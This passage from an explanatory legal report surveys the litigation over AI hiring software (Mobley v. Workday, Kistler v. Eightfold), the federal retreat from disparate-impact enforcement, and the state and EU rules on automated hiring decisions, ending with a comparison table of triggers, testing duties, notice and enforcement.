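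Lin distinguished between software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" and software that takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. A company that ranks candidates with its own model could be the employer's agent, especially if recruiters follow the ranking, while one that only stores interview recordings would be less likely to be. The employer can be liable in either case. Lin has not found that Workday discriminated. She was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

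In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over who might want to join his claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Unlike a class action, which includes people unless they opt out, this kind of "collective" includes only those who opt in. Workday objected that its customers could turn its AI features off and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) answered that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system put older people at a disadvantage.

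Workday had speculated that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, but more than 15,000 joined. The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs.

Lin made several further rulings in 2026:

- **Age.** In March she let the disparate-impact claims proceed, as Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on whether the age law lets job applicants bring such claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that it does not, so the same claim would fail in Illinois or Florida.
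- **California law.** On June 22 she ruled that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act could apply to Workday because the company allegedly built and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, note that the law can make a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, even towards applicants in other states.
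- **Disability.** The same ruling let a plaintiff with asthma who had survived cancer argue that the software detected signs of illness, such as medical leave, according to HR Dive.

In June, Lin also dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and removed a theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case involves three features, which two companies built with different data. Each customer, it argues, switches these features on and configures them for itself. Workday also says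 there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

This objection is stronger than it was in 2025, when Lin relied mainly on the allegations. She will now examine the evidence more closely, at a hearing on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If she breaks up the collective, each person would have to sue separately, and few could afford the experts needed to analyse the software. The same issue would arise with video interviews. Candidates scored by one standard model could rely on shared evidence more easily than candidates scored by models the vendor had tuned for each employer.

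### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the right to see a score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold over its scoring of job applicants, and their claim does not require them to prove that the scores are biased. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in January 2026, they allege that the company secretly collects information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. They argue that the results are consumer reports, like the background checks employers buy from specialist companies.

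The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report broadly. It includes information from a "consumer reporting agency" about someone's character or personal characteristics, if an employer uses it to decide whether to hire. If a candidate's score is such a report:

- the employer must tell her in a separate document that it will get the report, and obtain her written permission
- before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights
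- the company that produced the report must investigate if she disputes its accuracy

Local Law 144 gives her none of these rights. A wilful violation costs $100 to $1,000 per person, so violations affecting 2,000 applicants could cost $200,000 to $2 million.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold takes data from social media and other online sources (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026)). The company denies that it scrapes social media. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software that employers use to analyse information applicants have given them (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

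If the plaintiffs are right about Eightfold's sources, its argument would suit many video interview vendors better than it suits Eightfold. A vendor that scores only the answers a candidate recorded for one employer looks like a software supplier. A vendor that added online data, or reused the score when the candidate applied elsewhere, would look much more like a background-check company. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In. The court can still agree with the bureau's reasoning.

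### The federal case against disparate impact

In January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the EEOC removed from its website two explanations of how discrimination law applies to hiring software, but this did not change the laws they described. In the first, a 2022 document on disability, the agency warned that software analysing speech patterns could misjudge someone with a speech impediment. In the second, from 2023, it explained how employers could check for disparate impact under Title VII and how they could be liable for a vendor's tool.

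In April 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That September, the EEOC told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. On June 4, 2026, the agency adopted an enforcement plan that follows the order, according to K-12 Dive.

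Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. It reasons as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure private employers into doing so.
2. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others.
3. An employer that can be liable for unequal results alone has a reason to make decisions by race to avoid a lawsuit.
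4. Title VII is therefore constitutional only if disparate-impact claims are limited to practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination. The table shows how the Office's interpretation would change the retailer's case.

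| Step | EEOC's traditional approach | Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer analyses its parts | The candidate must show from the outset that the score caused the gap |
| Justification | The employer normally needs a validation study | The score need only be a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose |
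| Alternative | A similarly valid method with less impact | A method that is equally effective and no more costly or burdensome; a debatable case fails |

The retailer would probably win at the second step even without a study linking scores to performance, because the Office presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. At the third step, even the tiny difference in accuracy between Booth and colleagues' two models might let the retailer call the alternative debatable.

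Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this reasoning in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law protects every racial group and forbids only *unjustified* disparities, so an employer with a job-related test has no need to favour anyone. She cites a trucking company that used a test to reject women, many of whom had already done the work, without evidence that the test was related to driving. She also objects that *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court case the Office relies on, was about drawing electoral districts by race and raised different issues.

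The Office is right that the constitutional question is open. The Supreme Court avoided it in *Ricci* and warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based only on statistics would raise serious constitutional concerns. But Title VII already requires more than statistics. The Office's reading of the second step is hard to reconcile with the text, since a practice can be "helpful" without being a "necessity". And in 1991 Congress made employers responsible for proving that a practice is job-related, overturning a Supreme Court decision that had put the burden on workers. Presuming that tests are job-related largely returns that burden to workers.

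### What candidates, states and cities can still do

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Courts can reject it, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law. A candidate must first file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. If the agency declines to pursue it, she can request a right-to-sue notice. She then has to proceed without a government investigation and find a lawyer willing to pay for statistical analysis.

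The Office's opinion expressly does not address age claims, so it does not affect the Workday collective. Employers do have an easier defence to age claims, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The opinion also doesn't address the ADA's rules on accommodation, screening out and medical questions.

States can enforce their own discrimination laws and newer statutes on automated hiring. New York City's Human Rights Law is particularly demanding. Once a candidate shows that an employer's interview score has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that using the score bears a significant relationship to a significant business objective. If the candidate then produces substantial evidence of a less harmful alternative, the employer must prove that the alternative would not serve the business as well. An impact ratio of 0.70 in a Local Law 144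 audit could therefore create more legal risk for an employer under the older Human Rights Law than under Local Law 144 itself.

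## Rules on automated hiring in other US states and the European Union

Most other laws on automated hiring would cover an AI video score that makes up 45 percent of a candidate's overall rating, with her résumé making up the other 55 percent. New York City requires no bias audit in this case, because the résumé counts for more. However, none of these other laws requires the employer to publish impact ratios. Depending on the place, they prohibit discriminatory results, let a rejected candidate contest the decision, or require the vendor to test its product before selling it.

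### Illinois: liability for discriminatory effects

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773) amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if that use "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and requires them to give notice that they are using AI. The act defines AI as any system that infers from its input how to generate predictions or recommendations, which includes software that scores only a transcript, however little weight the employer gives the score.

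The amendment protects more groups than a New York City audit covers, including people over 40 and disabled people. But it doesn't require testing, so an employer may first learn of a disparity when a candidate complains.

Employers owe notice to "an employee", which the Act defines to include paid workers, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, without mentioning ordinary job applicants. Read literally, the duty would let an employer use AI to hire without telling the job applicants it assesses. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "recruitment" and "hiring", and the law firm Seyfarth, in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), reads the law as covering applicants. Employers should notify applicants in any case, since the state's older video-interview law already requires it.

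Rules proposed in May 2026 would have settled the question. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) expressly included prospective employees and gave the analysis of faces, voices or word choice in interviews as an example of a use that needs notice. It covered any output that "influences or facilitates" a decision. Each job posting would have had to state:

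- the product, its developer and its vendor
- the decision it influences and the types of job it is used for
- its purpose and the kinds of personal data it collects
- whom to ask about it, and how to request an accommodation

A candidate in New York City has no right to most of this information, including the product's name. But on June 2 the Illinois department withdrew its proposed rules so that it could consult other state agencies, and it gave no new timetable, Seyfarth reports. Illinois employers must therefore give notice but have no official rules on when or how to do so.

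It is also unclear whether an employer can defend a tool that has unequal results but measures something the job requires. Federal law allows that defence, but HB 3773 doesn't mention it. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* calls the amendment "a blanket ban" on AI tools that subject people to discrimination. A court could still decide that a justified disparity isn't discrimination.

A newer Illinois law, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, includes the defence. It covers any hiring method with a discriminatory effect, whether or not the method uses AI. The steps of a claim resemble those under Title VII, so an employer with a job-related method can still lose if a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. The Act protects "individuals", which plainly includes applicants. It takes effect on June 1, 2027, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744*.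 Some law firms expected an earlier date, including Barnes & Thornburg, which thought before the governor signed the bill that it would take effect immediately or on January 1.

The new Act leaves the AI clause in place, so a candidate could argue that Illinois deliberately holds software to a stricter standard than other hiring methods. Candidates can file a charge with the state or a civil complaint in an Illinois circuit court, according to SHRM.

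### California: testing as evidence, and a privacy rule about human involvement

California has two sets of rules on automated hiring, from different agencies. The first applies the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated systems that make an employment decision or help a person make one. These rules took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). JD Supra's *California's Wait Is Nearly Over* reports that they name the analysis of facial expression, word choice and voice in online interviews. *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* (Ward, 2025) also lists the measurement of personality traits, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by dropping face and voice analysis.

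Law firms disagree about whether employers must test for bias. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, of the firm Littler, write that the rules "require anti-bias testing". Barnes & Thornburg advise employers to document their testing so that they can show they comply. Barnes & Thornburg's advice is closer to the rules, which do not require testing but make it relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider whether the employer tested at all, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and the employer's response to them.

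This gives employers a reason to test for bias and to disclose the results. Workday withheld its bias tests from the plaintiffs in *Mobley* because its lawyers had commissioned them. An employer that did the same in California could hardly ask a court to count the tests in its favor while keeping the results secret.

California employers must also keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). A candidate who sues two years after an interview may find the original scores more useful than a published average. New York City, by contrast, lets an employer take down last year's audit when it posts a new one.

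No state enforcement action against an interview tool under these rules appears to be public. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing regulatory attention, but the most important development of 2026 came in a private lawsuit, *Mobley*, when the court ruled in June that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday itself.

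The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the other set of rules. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, and those that already use automated hiring decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. The trigger is narrow, because the technology must replace human decision-making or substantially replace it. A recruiter's involvement takes the tool outside the rules only if she:

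- knows how to interpret the score
- analyses it together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision

A recruiter who rejects every candidate in a low tier without opening their recordings fails this test. If the recruiter instead reads every résumé and gives the score 45 percent of the weight, the process probably passes, so the employer would have no obligations under these rules.

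Where the rules apply, the employer must notify candidates before using the tool and, on request, explain how it worked in their case. Candidates can normally opt out, unless the employer lets them appeal to a human reviewer. In hiring, the employer also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception therefore needs evidence of validity, which Local Law 144 doesn't require. Candidates can't sue under these rules, and the agency might not examine the evidence unless it investigates.

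California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with SB 7, which would have required notice to job applicants, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Ogletree. On September 30, 2026, he signed a narrower successor, SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires a person to corroborate any disciplinary or termination decision that relies primarily on software, and entitles the employee to notice afterwards. It gives no such rights to job applicants or to employees denied promotion by software.

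One clause of SB 947 does apply to hiring, because it forbids employers to use automated systems to violate any employment or civil rights law. That conduct was already illegal, but the clause adds a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An earlier draft, collected with the bill's other versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), also let workers sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

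### Colorado: an explanation and a second look

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the most ambitious state law on automated decisions, but it never took effect. It would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and would have required most employers to assess the impact of their tools every year. The legislature postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily barred enforcement, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

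Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14. Some guides wrongly attribute the bill to Connecticut. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The lawsuit is now weaker because the new law drops the term "algorithmic discrimination," which xAI had argued was unconstitutionally vague, as the trade publication CFO Dive reports.

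The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job. A score worth 45 percent of a rating almost certainly does. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an application for a job in Denver would then proceed as follows:

1. The vendor gives the employer documentation of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review.
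2. The employer tells the candidate about the tool when she encounters it.
3. If the employer rejects her, it describes the tool's role in plain language within 30 days.
4. She can ask for her personal data, correct factual errors in it, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

These steps can help with a problem that group statistics can't reveal. If a candidate says "I led the team" and the software writes "I left the team", she has a good argument that the transcript contains factually incorrect personal data, because it is a record of what she said. A low communication score is harder to correct because it is a judgment, but a human reviewer could reconsider it after reading the right words. She would have to find the error first, and the value of the review depends on whether the reviewer listens to the recording.

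In exchange, Colorado no longer requires employers to look for patterns of discrimination, and a candidate can't detect such a pattern from her own file. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks it can be fixed.

The replacement also sets out how courts should divide fault between vendor and employer when someone sues under existing discrimination law, though it creates no new right to sue. It voids contract clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor whose model was at fault therefore can't rely on a contract that makes its customer pay. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts the audit and notice duties on employers and employment agencies.

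### New Jersey: general discrimination rules and a stalled bill

In December 2025 New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to hiring practices in general, including automated tools, so they cover a score that causes an unjustified disparity regardless of its weight in the candidate's rating. Employers don't have to audit the tools or disclose that they use them. A candidate can sue in state court without first filing a complaint with an agency, but she may not know that software scored her.

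A pending New Jersey bill, A4981, would require employers to obtain an independent assessment before using a covered system, give advance written notice and ensure meaningful human oversight (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*). Workers could challenge adverse decisions. An Assembly committee heard testimony from unions and businesses on November 16, 2026, but did not vote on the bill. At the same meeting, it advanced three other bills on AI in insurance, tenant screening and mortgage lending.

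If A4981 passed with these provisions, it would require an independent assessment, as New York City does, and allow appeals, as Colorado does. But much of the bill concerns workplace monitoring, such as keystroke logging and productivity quotas, and the notice it requires goes to workers and unions. How much it would help job applicants depends on the final definitions.

### The European Union: testing before sale

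The EU's AI Act classifies software for evaluating job candidates as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them for recruitment tools to December 2, 2027. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work already applies.

The Act classifies a tool by the purpose for which the vendor built it, not by how much weight an employer gives the score. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not those that profile people. Scoring a candidate's abilities from her answers is profiling, so a vendor could not qualify for the exemption by calling its tool a mere aid to recruiters.

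Most of the work falls on the vendor. Before selling the tool, it must:

- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- check whether the training and test data are suitable and could lead to discrimination
- document the system and test its accuracy
- design it so that a person can understand, override or stop it
- assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database

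For a recruitment tool, the vendor carries out that assessment itself, although it has a financial interest in the result. The assessment is much broader than New York City's audit, which must be done by an outside auditor but involves calculating only a few ratios. EU regulators can demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but they will examine only a fraction of the products on sale.

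Under the EU AI Act, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and assign a trained person with real authority to oversee it. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is using the tool. A candidate who believes that a decision has harmed her rights can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. She can also complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't give her a right to appeal or to claim damages.

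An employer can also take on the vendor's duties by putting its own name on the product or substantially modifying it. Replacing one interview question probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model on data about the employer's own staff might.

A product on the market before the deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a vendor could avoid the new duties by leaving an old scoring model unchanged. Replacing the underlying language model would probably end the exemption.

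Testing for racial bias is harder in Europe because data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, so many employers there could not calculate the ratios that New York City requires. The AI Act lets vendors process ethnicity data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they still need people willing to provide it.

### European limits on decisions made by software alone

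Candidates in Europe can already challenge a rejection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human involvement. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the candidate explicitly consents.

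Consent is a weak basis for automated hiring decisions when candidates need the job. Large employers have a better case for arguing that automation is necessary. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave the example of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications and might need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 200 applicants would struggle to make the same argument. Even where an exception applies, candidates can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

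Employers might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which concerned a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a vendor's low tier could itself be an automated decision if recruiters almost always follow it. The 45 percent score is less likely to qualify, because a strong résumé could outweigh it.

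In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a model uses hundreds of numbers that have no plain meaning, a vendor might have to show how a different answer would have changed the result.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for this kind of processing. A candidate can complain to a data protection authority. She can also sue for compensation, but she has to show that the violation harmed her.

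### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has so far declined to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against the act.

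An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. Only Congress or a court can override one, and as of early December 2026 neither appears to have overridden any of the state hiring rules described here. So employers still have to comply with them.

Future attempts at preemption would probably threaten some of these laws more than others. The House's moratorium exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable technology. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules and the Illinois Civil Rights Safeguard Act would fit that description well. Local Law 144, HB 3773's notice duty and Colorado's replacement law are more vulnerable because they single out automated tools. Title VII also expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require something that federal law forbids, so Congress would have to reverse a long-standing policy to displace them.

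### Which faults each law can catch

No single law would catch every fault an interview tool could have. If a tool gave Black candidates lower scores than white candidates, New York City's audit could make the gap public before anyone sued. The audit would miss a bias against people over 50, but candidates in Illinois, California or New Jersey could challenge that bias if they could find evidence of it.

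If the software got one candidate's words wrong, Colorado's law would give her the best chance to find and correct the mistake. If recruiters approved rejections without reviewing them, the GDPR would let a candidate demand a human decision and seek compensation. The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires the vendor to look for defects before any candidate records an answer. California's privacy rules discourage the use of a tool that doesn't measure ability to do the job, but only if the employer uses it to make decisions with almost no human involvement and doesn't let candidates opt out.

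| Law | Trigger | Testing duty | Notice | Human review or appeal | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Score decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person | Yearly independent audit by sex and race | 10 business days before use | Can request an alternative; employer may refuse | City |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Any AI used in hiring | None | Yes; timing and form unsettled | None | Candidates and state |
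| California civil-rights rules | System makes or assists a decision | None, but tests count as evidence | None | None, except as an accommodation | Candidates and state |
| California privacy rules | System replaces or nearly replaces human judgment | Risk assessment | Before use | Opt-out or appeal, with a hiring exception | State |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Tool materially influences a decision | None | At use, and within 30 days of rejection | Yes, on request | Attorney general |
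| New Jersey | Any practice with an unjustified disparate impact | None | None | None | Candidates and state |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Tool intended for recruitment | By the vendor, before sale and afterwards | Yes | Explanation only | Regulators |
| GDPR | Decision based solely on automated processing | Data protection impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Candidates and regulators |
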